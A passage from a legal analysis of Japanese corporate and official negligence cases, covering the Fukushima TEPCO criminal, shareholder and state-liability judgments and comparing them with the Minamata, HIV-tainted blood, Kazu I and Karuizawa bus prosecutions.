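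So the regulator could have taken about ten months from April 2008 and still left every reactor idle for a year before the accident. The length of the shutdown matters because fuel cools slowly. Kawai and colleagues calculated that after a year's shutdown, unit 1 would have produced about 526 kilowatts of heat, roughly 0.04 per cent of its output at full power. Its fuel would have needed at least 0.84 tonnes of water an hour, or about 600 tonnes over thirty days, compared with the 4,000 or so tonnes it needed in the first thirty days after the accident.

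If a reactor had been shut down for a year or more before the tsunami, even a complete loss of power would have left workers much more time to bring in water. A reactor stopped only days before would have been far more dangerous. At trial, the attorneys said that reliably preventing the accident also required keeping the reactor vessels full of water. The District Court dismissed this as an idea conceived after the accident that would have been technically difficult at the time. Such measures would have been much less important after a long shutdown.

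### The regulator's part and the limits of the theory

Kusano admitted that the state might not have issued an order promptly. He wrote that both this and whether the state should have issued one needed careful study.

There are good reasons to doubt that the regulator would have issued a binding order. The official who handled the seismic check did not think it should include the 2002 assessment. In June 2009, TEPCO's managers told Takekuro and others that the regulator had not objected to the plan to complete the check with the existing method. The High Court described the check as a voluntary exercise outside formal regulation, which would have made it an awkward basis for an order. Officials who understood the inspection rules would also have known that an order meant closing four reactors, which might have made them slower to sign one.

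But none of those officials had seen the 15.707-metre figure. A general statement that an earthquake could happen anywhere along 800 km of trench is easier to set aside than a calculation that puts one named plant under several metres of water. Outside experts involved in the check already wanted the assessment included, so a report in 2008 would at least have made it harder for the regulator to do nothing.

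Judges have disagreed about what the regulator should have done. Justice Miura Mamoru wrote in his dissent to the Supreme Court's 2022 judgment, quoted in a Chuo University article (2024), that the assessment made it possible to recognise, more than eight years before the accident, that the plant fell short of the technical standards. If so, the minister had grounds for an order long before TEPCO did its calculation. But in January 2024 the Tokyo High Court decided a compensation claim the other way. According to a Ministry of Justice summary (2024), it could not find that an order under Article 40 would have prevented the accident, whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable. Under Kusano's theory, such an order would only have needed to keep the reactors off, because he accepted that TEPCO could not have finished the works in time.

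Even so, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt how a government department would have reacted to a letter it never received. A court could make this easier by presuming that officials would have done what the law required, and Kusano's remark about what the state ought to have done is consistent with that. The presumption would be risky in a criminal trial, because the court could convict executives by assuming that the regulator would have been diligent when in fact it was not.

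It is also unclear which executives would have been guilty. Kusano wrote mostly about TEPCO's duty to report, but only individuals can commit professional negligence. The case is clearest against Muto, who knew the figure from June 2008. Takekuro heard in August that the result was high, but learned the figure only in April or May 2009. If he had reported it then, the regulator would still have had about nine months to issue an order that would have stopped every reactor by the day of the tsunami. As far as the evidence showed, Katsumata never learned the basis of the calculation.

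The attorneys had not charged a failure to report. Kusano thought they could have amended the charge to include it, because it was closely enough connected to the same facts, but he found no legal error in the lower courts' decision not to order or suggest the amendment. He said only that there might have been room to argue the offence on this basis. He also did not explain how foreseeable the deaths had to be for such a charge, given that the court had just found no realistic possibility of the tsunami.

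Scholars seem to have paid the opinion little attention so far. Maeda, whose commentary appeared thirteen days after the decision, quotes it at length but barely discusses its merits. He stresses that Kusano agreed with the outcome and saw no legal need for an amended charge, and adds that the criminal case is over and that the opinion's effect on the civil cases is impossible to predict. These points are accurate, but they leave out what is most useful to other executives, which is that they can easily tell whether they have sent a contested forecast to the regulator, even if they may never know whether it is good enough to justify closing a plant.

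## The civil judgments on the same tsunami warning

On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen for failing to prevent the Fukushima accident. The same court had acquitted three of them, Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto, of professional negligence in 2019. The fourth was Shimizu Masataka, a former president. Both cases depended on the 2002 long-term assessment and the 2008 tsunami calculation. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025.

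### What each side had to prove

Claimants in a Japanese civil case carry the burden of proof, as prosecutors do in a criminal case, but they need to show only a high degree of probability. That standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt but higher than the "more likely than not" test used in English civil cases.

The criminal and civil cases also involved different duties. The criminal charge concerned the care that the executives owed to the people who were killed or injured, while the shareholders relied on the duty of care that directors owe to their company. The harm in the shareholders' suit was the money that the accident cost TEPCO. They sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO.

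Evacuees brought a third kind of claim, against the state, for not using its power under Article 40 of the Electricity Business Act to make TEPCO protect the plant. A failure to regulate is unlawful only if it is extremely unreasonable, and claimants must also show that regulation would have prevented the harm. The evacuees did not have to prove fault to claim from TEPCO, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident whether or not anyone was to blame.

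| Case | Measure the judges considered | View of the 2002 assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial (final in 2025) | Shutdown | Did not show a realistic possibility | Acquittal |
| Shareholders, District Court (2022) | Watertight buildings and equipment | Reliable enough to require action | Four executives liable |
| Shareholders, High Court (2025) | Shutdown | Deserved respect but could not justify a shutdown | Claim dismissed |
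| Evacuees against the state, Supreme Court (2022) | Sea wall | Not decided | State not liable |

### The award against four executives

The shareholders had claimed 22 trillion yen. The District Court awarded 7.083 trillion for compensation to victims, 4.623 trillion for decontamination and waste storage, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the total was probably the largest award ever made by a Japanese court.

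The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that the judges thought the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading earthquake and tsunami researchers had compiled it. They took a similar view of the 15.7-metre calculation. They called it extremely irrational and unforgivable that Muto decided to refer the question to the civil engineers without starting any protective work. They held Takekuro liable for agreeing to that decision in August 2008, and Katsumata and Shimizu liable because they heard in February 2009 that a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible and did not question the nuclear division's plan.

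The judges also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, and that this could have prevented the accident. They noted that TEPCO had already done such work in parts of the plant, and that other companies had done it elsewhere. The presiding judge, Asakura Yoshihide, had visited Fukushima Daiichi in October 2021, which no other judge in the Fukushima cases had done.

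The two-year estimate determined who had to pay damages. The court found that a fifth defendant, the former managing director Komori Akio, had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010. Because that was just eight months before the tsunami, the judges could not find it highly probable that he would have prevented the accident. If Katsumata and Shimizu had ordered the work on the day of the February 2009 meeting, exactly twenty-five months before the tsunami, TEPCO would have had only about a month to spare.

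### The reversal of June 2025

When Katsumata died, the civil claim against him passed to one of his children, who accepted the inheritance with liability limited to the value of the estate. The other heirs renounced their inheritance.

The Tokyo High Court dismissed the shareholders' whole claim on 6 June 2025. In its judgment, published by Courts of Japan, the court first held in the shareholders' favour that, as in the criminal case, foreseeability required only that the directors could foresee any tsunami above the 10-metre site. TEPCO had built no defences against such a tsunami, and a metre of water could have cut off all power.

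The judges then asked what the directors would have had to do if they could foresee such a tsunami. They reasoned that foresight concrete enough to require urgent protection meant that the tsunami might come at any time, so running the reactors during the works would mean accepting the risk of disaster. The directors would therefore have had to order a shutdown, and the evidence had to be strong enough to justify one, both to people who feared an accident and to people who feared the effects of losing the power.

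Those effects would have been large, because TEPCO would have had to close two nuclear plants. The 2008 calculation also showed flooding at the site of Fukushima Daini, the company's other plant in the prefecture. Together the two plants generated about 23 per cent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Fuel for thermal power stations cost the company 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel, and the judges expected that TEPCO would eventually have had to raise its prices.

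In the criminal case, the designated attorneys had, before the trial, dropped every measure except a shutdown. The shareholders, who had not dropped any, argued that watertight buildings alone would have been enough. The High Court disagreed. It reasoned that engineers before the accident would first have planned walls to keep the site dry, especially against water three to five metres above it. It also noted that no scientific finding ruled out a tsunami during the two years the work would have taken.

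The second reason goes too far. The judges treated any duty to act as a duty to stop operating, which ruled out the ordinary response to a moderate risk, reducing it while keeping the plants running. At the assessment's rate of one tsunami earthquake in 530 years off Fukushima, the chance of one occurring in any two-year period was about 0.4 per cent. A director could reasonably think that too small to justify closing two plants and still think it wrong to leave the buildings unprotected for decades.

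Their own findings show that people in the industry had thought of this response. Soon after Muto's decision, TEPCO's engineers showed other power companies a plan for TEPCO to take whatever measures it could before the civil engineers revised their method. The Japan Atomic Power Company did something similar at Tokai No. 2. It calculated that an earthquake like the one in 1896 would bring water to 12.24 metres, above the embankment it was planning, so it also fitted waterproof doors, shutters and barriers. It finished the work in September 2009 without shutting the plant down because of the tsunami risk. The High Court answered that concrete foresight of a disaster was not the company's reason for acting, and that the work did not make the buildings fully watertight. Both points may be right, but neither shows that a shutdown was the only step TEPCO's directors could have taken.

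The judges mostly repeated the criminal courts' doubts about the assessment, but they added evidence from the drafting panel's minutes. The panel had been unsure where the 1611 earthquake began, and its secretariat preferred to place it off Sanriku "as a warning". The panel's chair later called this a second-best solution and worried that counting fewer earthquakes would weaken the warning. The judges concluded that the panel had not reached its view on purely scientific grounds.

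Without the 1611 earthquake, the panel would have counted two earthquakes in 400 years instead of three, and the same formula would still have given a chance of about 14 per cent in thirty years, instead of 20. The academic who had suggested that its source was near Hokkaido withdrew the idea in 2003.

The judges rejected Muto's testimony that the meeting of 10 June 2008 never got as far as protective works, finding that his staff had spent more than an hour and a half presenting the calculation and possible defences. But they excused him because nobody had conveyed any urgency. Neither his staff nor the academics and officials who later gave evidence had expected such a tsunami soon. This is good evidence that the directors had no reason to panic, but weaker evidence that they had no reason to prepare, since an event expected once in several centuries will hardly ever seem urgent.

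The shareholders had also argued that the scale of a nuclear accident called for a broader duty. The High Court replied that damages depend on fault, and that the law had already dealt with the danger by making TEPCO liable regardless of fault. But the judges limited this reasoning to conduct before the accident. They wrote that courts should from now on hold directors of nuclear operators to a stricter duty and require less concrete foreseeability before finding them liable.

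### Why the state was not liable

The Supreme Court's ruling of 17 June 2022 covered four lawsuits, and the High Courts had found against the state in three of them, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body. Three of the four justices ruled for the state. The Supreme Court held that the evacuees had not shown that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident. It did not decide whether the minister should have foreseen the tsunami.

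The majority started from the industry's practice of keeping reactor sites dry. They reasoned that an order based on the assessment would very probably have led to a sea wall designed for the calculated tsunami, mainly on the south-eastern side. The actual tsunami came from the east as well as the south-east, and the water around the main buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, compared with a calculated maximum of about 2.6 metres. The majority thought a great deal of water would probably still have entered the site despite the wall, and that there was a considerable possibility of a similar accident.

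Justice Kusano Koichi, who later wrote the opinion on TEPCO's duty to report, tested this conclusion in a different way. Excusing the state merely because the earthquake was bigger than forecast might seem unfair, so he asked whether the forecast earthquake would have caused a similar accident at the unprotected plant. He thought it probably would not have. The shaking would have been too weak to cut the outside power supply, and units 1 and 2 would probably have kept that supply. Unit 3 happened to be drawing power through unit 2 that day because of construction work, and unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. He wrote that he was horrified by how much depended on chance, and that this could itself be a strong reason for finding that the state had a duty to act.

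His 2022 and 2025 opinions appear to conflict. In 2022 he agreed that an order would probably not have prevented the accident, yet in 2025 he argued that an order could have kept the reactors shut until the works were complete. Timing probably explains the difference. The evacuees said the minister should have acted soon after 2002, which would have left time to finish a wall and restart the reactors behind it. If the order had come in 2008, the wall would have been unfinished in March 2011 and the reactors still idle. If both opinions are right, a late order would have protected people better than an early one. That is logically possible, but it shows how much the majority's conclusion depended on assuming that TEPCO would have built only a wall.

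### Justice Miura's dissent

Justice Miura Mamoru rejected that assumption. The technical standard required operators to take suitable measures if a tsunami might damage a reactor. Miura read this as covering extremely rare but possible tsunamis, with any scientific uncertainty resolved in favour of safety. On this reading, disagreement among seismologists was no reason to wait. The C grades reflected the small number of past earthquakes, and the government's disaster planners had left out the area off Fukushima for policy reasons. He concluded that the minister could have recognised the need for an order by about July 2003.

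TEPCO would then have had more than seven and a half years. Miura thought it would have built a wall on the eastern side as well, because the calculated water level there was close to the height of the site. The High Court's figures in the shareholder case support him. The calculated level in front of units 1 to 4 was 9.3 metres, only 70 centimetres below the ground they stood on. But a wall with a modest margin above 9.3 metres would not have held back the actual tsunami.

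His argument therefore depends on watertight doors and openings. A wall would have taken years to build, and Miura held that TEPCO could not leave its emergency power supply exposed in the meantime. Sealing the doors and openings would have been much quicker, and would have given a second layer of protection once the wall was finished. He thought it highly probable that the two together would have prevented the accident, because the buildings' frames survived the real tsunami and a wall would have reduced the amount of water. This is plausible but far from certain, since doors designed for the calculated flood would have needed a very large safety margin to withstand the much deeper real one.

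The majority had objected that hardly anyone before the accident proposed protecting a flooded reactor site. Justice Kanno Hiroyuki, who presided, compared the case to a railway accident that a safety device would have prevented, although neither the law nor industry practice required one. Miura answered that the law already obliged TEPCO to protect its reactors against tsunamis. He added that experts could not have discussed defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami because TEPCO had not published the calculation. Miura's argument is better because it stops a company and its regulator from relying on a lack of debate that they helped to cause.

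Other courts have followed the majority. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court made final eight High Court judgments in evacuees' suits. The suits involved about 1,900 people, going by the figures in the education ministry's list *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). One of the judgments was the Tokyo High Court's January 2024 ruling on Article 40. According to the Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court also held that the state could not have foreseen that a repeat of the earthquake of 869 would flood the site.

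### How much the acquittals owed to criminal law

The 2025 reversal makes it hard to attribute the acquittals mainly to the criminal burden of proof. The civil judges gave no sign that the shareholders had nearly proved their case. They doubted the assessment for most of the same reasons as the criminal courts, and they applied the same principle that liability depends on fault. A prosecutor who had to meet only the civil burden would probably have lost before them too.

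The civil courts still did not agree that the science was poor. The High Court itself wrote that operators should respect the assessment and that a 6 per cent chance in thirty years was not low. The Supreme Court majority in 2022 called the 15.7-metre calculation reasonable and suitably cautious, whereas the criminal judges thought it combined two incompatible methods. The criminal and civil High Court judgments did agree that only very strong evidence could oblige executives to shut down a nuclear plant. The District Court instead considered watertight doors and found that the same warning justified them.

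Criminal procedure still mattered because it had left only the shutdown to argue about. The shareholders could argue for a cheaper measure, watertight work, and they won with that argument in the District Court. Their lawyer Kawai Hiroyuki said in June 2025 that they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. If the Supreme Court agrees with the District Court about watertight work, the surviving executives could owe their former company trillions of yen, even though their omission was not a crime.

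## Convictions under scientific uncertainty: Minamata and HIV-tainted blood

Japanese courts have convicted company executives, and one civil servant, over deaths from dangers that scientists did not yet fully understand. In the late 1950s the chemical company Chisso discharged methylmercury into the sea at Minamata, in Kumamoto Prefecture. In 1986 the drug company Green Cross sold a blood product contaminated with HIV. The judges in the Minamata case convicted the defendants, although they said, like the judges in the later JR West and TEPCO cases, that a vague fear was not enough to convict.

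### The new outlet at Minamata

Chisso's factory made the industrial chemical acetaldehyde using mercury as a catalyst. The process also produced methylmercury, which left the factory in the wastewater, built up in fish and shellfish, and damaged the brains of people who ate them. Between 1953 and 1958, 88 people living around Minamata Bay fell ill.

By the summer of 1958, suspicion had settled on the factory, although nobody had yet identified the poison. According to the Fukuoka High Court's appeal judgment, published by Courts of Japan, a health ministry official told a parliamentary committee on 24 June 1958 that the disease came from eating fish contaminated by some kind of metal, and that the factory's waste water was the confirmed source. In a letter of 7 July, the ministry more cautiously called this a presumption. The other suspected sources, including a slaughterhouse and dumped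 munitions, had been ruled out by then. Researchers at Kumamoto University pointed to organic mercury in July 1959, and the government accepted their conclusion only in 1968.

The plant manager, Nishida Eiichi, read the committee's minutes and received the letter. The president, Yoshioka Kiichi, had learned of both from newspapers by 16 July. On 4 August Nishida approved a ¥550,000 scheme to redirect the acetaldehyde waste from the bay, through a storage pool, to the mouth of the Minamata River. The plant began using the new outlet in early September. Until then, the only known patient from the area north of the river mouth was a child whose mother had eaten fish from the bay. In 1959, 12 of the 18 people who fell ill lived in that area.

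Prosecutors did not charge Yoshioka and Nishida until 4 May 1976. In *川本裁判の展開と影響*, the legal scholar Togo Yoshiro lists the pursuit of Chisso's criminal liability among the effects of the earlier trial of Kawamoto Teruo, a patient charged with injuring Chisso employees. The Kumamoto District Court convicted both men of professional negligence on 22 March 1979 and sentenced each to two years in prison, suspended for three years. The Fukuoka High Court dismissed their appeals in September 1982, and the Supreme Court made the convictions final on 29 February 1988.

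The charge named seven victims, but the convictions covered only two. One was a fisherman who fell ill in 1959 and died in December 1971. The other was a child poisoned in the womb, who was born in August 1960 and died in June 1973. The lower courts held that the time limit for prosecution had expired for the other five. The Supreme Court thought this was a mistake, because a single continuous act of negligence had caused all the deaths and injuries. However, the prosecutors had not appealed on that point.

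### Why the compound did not matter

The defence argued that the two men could be guilty only if they could have foreseen that the waste water contained a particular chemical that attacks the brain. The High Court held that it was enough that they could foresee people falling ill and dying from fish contaminated by some poison in the factory's waste, because anyone who could foresee this had every reason to keep the waste water on the site. The same reasoning had been used to convict the production chief in the Morinaga milk case, who could not have known which substance the dealer would deliver.

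By this reasoning, the rule that a gap in knowledge is no excuse applies only when filling the gap would not have changed what the defendant had to do. If the prosecution had accused Nishida of failing to install a filter that removed mercury but not other metals, the identity of the poison would have mattered. The JR West presidents did not know which of their curves was especially dangerous, so they could not know where to put the equipment.

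The High Court went furthest in finding harm foreseeable in the case of the child. Pathologists first heard a report of Minamata disease in unborn children in April 1963, and doctors treated this child as having cerebral palsy until May 1973, a month before the child died. The judges nevertheless held that anyone who knew how severe the disease was, and that it came from food, could easily have inferred that a pregnant woman might pass it to her baby. The time doctors took to draw that inference suggests it was harder than the judges held.

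Both convictions depended on this finding. The time limit for bringing charges was three years, so prosecutors could not have brought a charge over the fisherman's death alone after December 1974. The child's death extended the deadline, and they filed the charge about five weeks before it passed. The Supreme Court addressed a different objection, that the child was not yet a person when the poisoning occurred. It held that an unborn child counts as part of its mother's body, so the defendants had injured a person and caused a person's death. It did not discuss whether the defendants could have foreseen harm to unborn children.

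### Who discharged the waste, and what it did

The defence also argued that neither man had discharged any waste, since the company ran the factory and they had only general authority over it. The High Court answered that factory waste flows out more or less automatically once a manager has decided where to send it. It compared Nishida's approval to pressing a button that starts a machine.

Yoshioka, the company's president, had not approved the new outlet himself. Company rules let the plant manager approve a scheme of this size, and head office showed Yoshioka a copy afterwards, in September 1958. The court held that he was in a position to know of the outlet, had the authority to stop its use, and let it continue. The JR West presidents had also left the relevant decisions to a subordinate, which helped to acquit them. Yoshioka's position was worse because he knew from the newspapers that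 officials blamed his factory's waste for a fatal disease, so he could see what a new outlet might do without any technical analysis.

By the time of the trial, nobody seriously disputed that the factory's methylmercury caused Minamata disease, but the defence denied that the discharge at the river mouth had caused these deaths. It suggested that the victims had eaten fish contaminated by the old outlet. It also put the dose needed to cause the disease at 100 milligrams, while the judges thought 20 to 30 milligrams might be enough. On the cause of the deaths, the judges relied mainly on the sudden appearance of patients north of the river mouth, together with medical evidence about each victim, such as the fact that the child's two older sisters did not have the disease.

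According to a Ministry of the Environment summary, the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling dated the government's civil liability from January 1960, about seventeen months after Nishida approved the new outlet. The two dates are not strictly comparable, because the state and the prefecture could act only through particular regulations, while Chisso's managers could stop their own discharge without them.

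### Blood products and the risk estimates of 1985

People with haemophilia lack a protein that blood needs to clot, which is factor VIII in haemophilia A and factor IX in haemophilia B. In the early 1980s many Japanese patients received concentrates of these proteins made from plasma that drug companies collected in the United States, some of it from donors with HIV. Heating a concentrate inactivates the virus. By May 1996, 1,868 people in Japan had caught HIV from unheated concentrates and 438 of them had died, according to the Osaka High Court's judgment in the Green Cross case, published by Courts of Japan.

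Victims sued the state and five companies in 1989, and the first of them settled in March 1996 for ¥45 million each. About 1,400 had settled by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The criminal cases concerned only two patients. Niwa Masao's *日本における薬害エイズ*, written before the verdicts, called the prosecutions the first attempt to hold the health ministry and the heads of drug companies criminally liable for a large drug disaster.

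By 1985 specialists knew that about 30 per cent of Japan's 3,000 or more haemophilia patients had antibodies to HIV, but they disagreed about what this meant. Some Japanese doctors were still unsure in 1986 or 1987 whether many of these patients would ever develop AIDS, since few had. Researchers who attended an international conference in Atlanta in April 1985 came back with a much grimmer view. The table gives the estimates recorded in the Green Cross judgment.

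| Source | People expected to develop AIDS |
|---|---|
| Atlanta conference, as reported in Japan around June 1985 | 7–14% of those with antibodies, with milder related illness in another 23–26% |
| Paper at a Green Cross staff meeting, August 1985 | 2–7% a year, or 20 to 71 of 1,015 infected patients in Japan |
| University researcher's remark to Green Cross, October 1985 | Several hundred people in Japan in 1986 or 1987 |
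| Green Cross's vice-president, recalling his own view at the time | 0.6% or less of those with antibodies |
| Actual number by May 1996 | 630 of 1,868 infected people, or 34% |

By July 1985 the ministry had recognised AIDS in five of the roughly 900 infected haemophilia patients. Dividing five by 900 gives a figure close to the vice-president's, but it leaves out everyone who would fall ill later. That is a serious mistake with a disease that the Atlanta researchers said took four years or more to appear.

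### The injections of May and June 1985

Abe Takeshi, a leading authority on haemophilia, headed the department that set treatment policy for the disease at Teikyo University Hospital in Tokyo. Between 12 May and 7 June 1985, a doctor in the department gave a patient three injections of unheated factor VIII for bleeding that did not threaten his life. The patient caught HIV and later died of AIDS.

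Abe had more warning than most doctors. An American laboratory had tested 48 of his patients in 1984 and found antibodies in 23. In March 1985 newspapers reported AIDS in two haemophilia patients at his hospital, and a ministry committee confirmed both cases on 30 May, while the injections continued.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted Abe on 28 March 2001. It found that he could have foreseen a patient's death from AIDS, but that the degree of foreseeability was low. It then considered what an ordinary haemophilia specialist would have done, and found that most were still using unheated concentrates. Japan had not yet approved heated factor VIII, and the main alternative, cryoprecipitate, was an older, less refined preparation with medical difficulties of its own. The judges held that continuing the usual treatment did not breach a criminal duty when foreseeability was so low. The prosecutors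 appealed, but Abe died in April 2005 before the appeal was over.

On 19 April 1985 the World Health Organization recommended that countries use heated or similarly treated concentrates. A Japanese medical journal reported the recommendation in its issue of 8 June, the day after the last injection. The ministry approved heated factor VIII from five companies in July.

It is less clear that the lack of a substitute should excuse everyone involved. American regulators approved a heated concentrate in March 1983, according to a dissenting opinion in a civil case published by the Supreme Court of Japan, and its manufacturer announced two months later that it would recall the unheated version. Japan took more than two years longer to approve one. The reasoning is fair when applied to the injections, because a doctor with a bleeding patient can use only the products available. It would be a poor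 defence for anyone accused of causing the delay.

### Green Cross after January 1986

Green Cross obtained approval for a heated factor IX concentrate on 17 December 1985 and began selling it on 10 January 1986, but it also kept selling the unheated version. On 9 January, the company had instructed sales staff to ask customers with close ties to the firm to keep using the unheated product, and to send the heated one first to customers who might otherwise buy from a competitor.

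Between 13 January and 10 February the company sold 160 vials of the unheated product to a wholesaler. Seven reached an Osaka hospital in late March, and doctors there gave three to a patient between 1 and 3 April. The patient had liver disease, not haemophilia, and in later rounds of the same treatment the doctors used a different drug to control bleeding. The patient had developed AIDS by 1993 and died in December 1995.

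In February 2000 the Osaka District Court sentenced the former president, Matsushita Renzo, to two years in prison and the former vice-president, Suyama Tadakazu, to eighteen months. It also convicted the former head of production, who died before the High Court ruled. On 21 August 2002 the High Court reduced the sentences to eighteen and fourteen months, partly because both men had since apologised to the family and paid ¥30 million each to settle a shareholders' suit, but it refused to suspend them.

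The High Court thought that Suyama, a doctor who ran the company's research, could have expected about 10 per cent of infected haemophilia patients to develop AIDS, and about 30 per cent to have either AIDS or a related illness. It did not require a high probability. The judges wrote that a company could not tell the dead they had been unlucky, and that terrible disasters would follow if it had no duty until science had explained every step from injection to death.

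The judges in the HIV-tainted blood case held that the danger was recognisable even though experts disagreed about it. They reasoned that the optimistic doctors had not disproved the Atlanta findings but had only pointed to another possibility. This reasoning would have helped the prosecution in the TEPCO case, where the judges took almost the opposite approach. They discounted the 2002 long-term assessment because it gave little positive evidence for its conclusions.

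These passages carry limited weight because the executives admitted their guilt and appealed only against their sentences, so nobody contested foreseeability. The Atlanta findings were also better evidence than the assessment, since they rested on patients whom doctors had followed.

Much of the High Court's judgment concerns the heated product. The court held that the start of its sales had changed the situation decisively, and distinguished the case on this ground from the prosecutions over the 1985 injections. The company said it had been short of heated stock. The judges found that it had based this claim on expected sales of 2,000 vials a month, a figure that reflected its hope of winning customers from its rivals. It had never sold many more than 1,450 a month. By March it had too much of the heated product, and it imported no more until June.

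Green Cross had also told hospitals since June 1985 that its unheated factor IX came only from Japanese plasma, although much of the plasma was American. Matsushita let the claim stand because withdrawing it would have damaged the company's reputation. The lie made the negligence much worse and may have led the hospital to use the product, but the duty to stop selling the product did not depend on the lie.

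Several competitors were still selling unheated factor IX made from American plasma, and the ministry had not told anyone to stop. The High Court treated both facts only as reasons for a lighter sentence. In the JR West case, similar facts about other railways and the regulator helped to acquit the presidents. The two decisions are consistent, because the railways' omissions suggested that the danger was hard to see, while Green Cross had described the danger in its own documents. In its application for approval of the heated product, the company had called such products urgently needed against AIDS.

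### The official who left the matter to the companies

Matsumura Akihito headed the health ministry's biologics division, which was responsible for blood products, from July 1984 to June 1986. Prosecutors charged him over both deaths. On 28 September 2001 the Tokyo District Court acquitted him over the Teikyo patient, convicted him over the Osaka patient, and sentenced him to one year in prison, suspended for two years. The Tokyo High Court upheld both findings in March 2005, and the Supreme Court of Japan made the conviction final on 3 March 2008.

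The lower courts found that by the end of 1985 he could have foreseen deaths from continued use of the unheated products. In December, members of two advisory panels had said that the ministry should act against unheated products once heated ones were approved, and he had received the minutes. From January, two companies could supply more heated factor IX than they had previously sold unheated. The courts held that he should have had both companies stop selling the unheated product and recall unused stock, and made sure that doctors avoided unnecessary injections.

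His lawyers replied that officials have no duty to give informal guidance, and that drug companies and doctors are primarily responsible for safety. The Supreme Court largely accepted this as a general rule, and agreed that a regulator's inaction does not in itself make an individual official criminally liable, even where the state might have to pay damages.

The court made an exception because nobody else was likely to prevent the deaths. Doctors and patients could not tell which vials contained the virus. The state had approved the products, and without a clear policy from the ministry the companies were likely to keep selling them, as Green Cross did. The justices wrote that medical questions remained open, but that people were already developing AIDS from these products and no effective treatment existed. These facts were enough to create a criminal duty for the official at the centre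 of the ministry's response.

The result is somewhat hard on Matsumura, who had pushed for rapid approval of heated products. His work made them available, which made it negligent to leave the unheated ones on sale. If he had delayed the approvals until the summer of 1986, the reasoning behind his acquittal over the first death might also have applied to the second, although prosecutors could then have charged him with the delay.

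### How a substitute lowered the foreseeability needed

Knowledge of the danger improved between the two sets of injections. The ministry's count of haemophilia patients with AIDS in Japan rose from three at the end of May 1985 to seven at the end of January 1986. In the United States, the number of such patients rose from 71 in April 1985 to 135 in January 1986. The Atlanta estimates also had time to reach more Japanese doctors. But the estimates hardly changed, and some specialists still doubted them in early 1986.

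The alternatives changed much more. In May 1985 a doctor who gave up unheated factor VIII would have had to use a less convenient or less effective treatment, so a court had to weigh a modest and disputed risk of AIDS against that loss. In January 1986 a patient who switched to heated factor IX lost practically nothing. Some specialists had worried that heating might alter the proteins, but the ministry had approved the product. Even a risk of a few per cent was therefore enough to require the switch.

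A cheap remedy was not enough by itself, however, as the JR West acquittals show. The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Harm already occurring | Source known | Alternative available | Defendant's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chisso | 88 patients by 1958 | Factory waste, strongly suspected | Keeping the waste on site, at uncertain cost | Chose or could close the outlet | Convicted |
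| Green Cross and Matsumura, 1986 | Several deaths in Japan, many cases abroad | Unheated concentrates | Heated product on sale | Set sales policy or supervised the sellers | Convicted |
| Abe and Matsumura, 1985 | First cases in Japan | Unheated concentrates | No heated factor VIII in Japan | Set treatment policy or supervised the sellers | Acquitted |
| JR West | None on this curve | Curve not identified as dangerous | Cheap equipment | Could order it | Acquitted |
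| TEPCO | None at this plant | Disputed forecast | Shutdown | Could order it | Acquitted |

Chisso fits the pattern least well on the question of alternatives. The High Court did not ask what it would have cost to keep the waste on the site. This was at least technically possible, since the company began pumping the waste back into the factory in October 1959, but contaminated water kept seeping out of the pool. Stopping the mercury completely in 1958 might have meant stopping acetaldehyde production. The judges may have cared less about cost because people were already dying and because Nishida's own action had spread the poison to a new stretch of coast.

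### Continuing harm and single events

A defence lawyer in a case like TEPCO's could fairly object that these convictions have little bearing on rare disasters. Chisso and Green Cross were doing something every day that had already made people ill, and the question was whether it would continue to do so, whereas at Fukushima Daiichi it was whether the harm would ever begin.

The probabilities in the two cases also differ. If Suyama had been right that only 0.6 per cent of infected people would develop AIDS, six cases would be expected among every thousand infected patients. If each person's risk were independent, the chance of no cases would be about one in 400. So even on his estimate, a company that kept infecting people could be almost certain that some of them would die. The headquarters' estimate for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was 6 per cent in thirty years, which leaves a 94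 per cent chance of no such earthquake in that period, so an executive who ignores a danger of that kind will usually see no harm result.

The objection is stronger for Minamata than for the blood products. In January 1986 most of the deaths from unheated concentrates were still years away. The Green Cross executives had to act largely on a forecast that some Japanese specialists rejected, and they went to prison for ignoring it. But that forecast was based on patients who had already fallen ill from the same kind of product, whereas the 2002 assessment could not be based on any recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

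These rulings therefore suggest that prosecutors in a rare-disaster case need not prove the exact mechanism, and that disagreement among experts is a weak excuse for refusing a cheap and safe alternative. Prosecutors still have to show that the defendant had good reason to expect the event. In these two disasters, the first patients' illnesses largely established that.

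## Company heads convicted in 2026: the Kazu I sinking and the Karuizawa bus crash

On 22 May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld prison sentences for the president and the former operations manager of a company whose ski-tour bus crashed near Karuizawa in 2016. On 17 June the Kushiro District Court sentenced the president of a tour-boat company to five years, the maximum under Article 211, over the sinking of the Kazu I in 2022. None of the three men was on board. The warning came from the driver's work history in the bus case and from a weather forecast in the boat case, rather than from earlier victims. Public prosecutors brought both cases without a vote by a citizens' panel.

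### A forecast far beyond the company's limit

The Kazu I left port on the Shiretoko Peninsula in Hokkaido at about 10 a.m. on 23 April 2022 with 24 passengers, a captain and a deckhand. It was to sail to the cape at the tip of the peninsula and return by about 1.15 p.m. It sank shortly after 1.20 p.m., in water of about 3°C. Searchers recovered 20 bodies, and six people are still missing, according to AFP.

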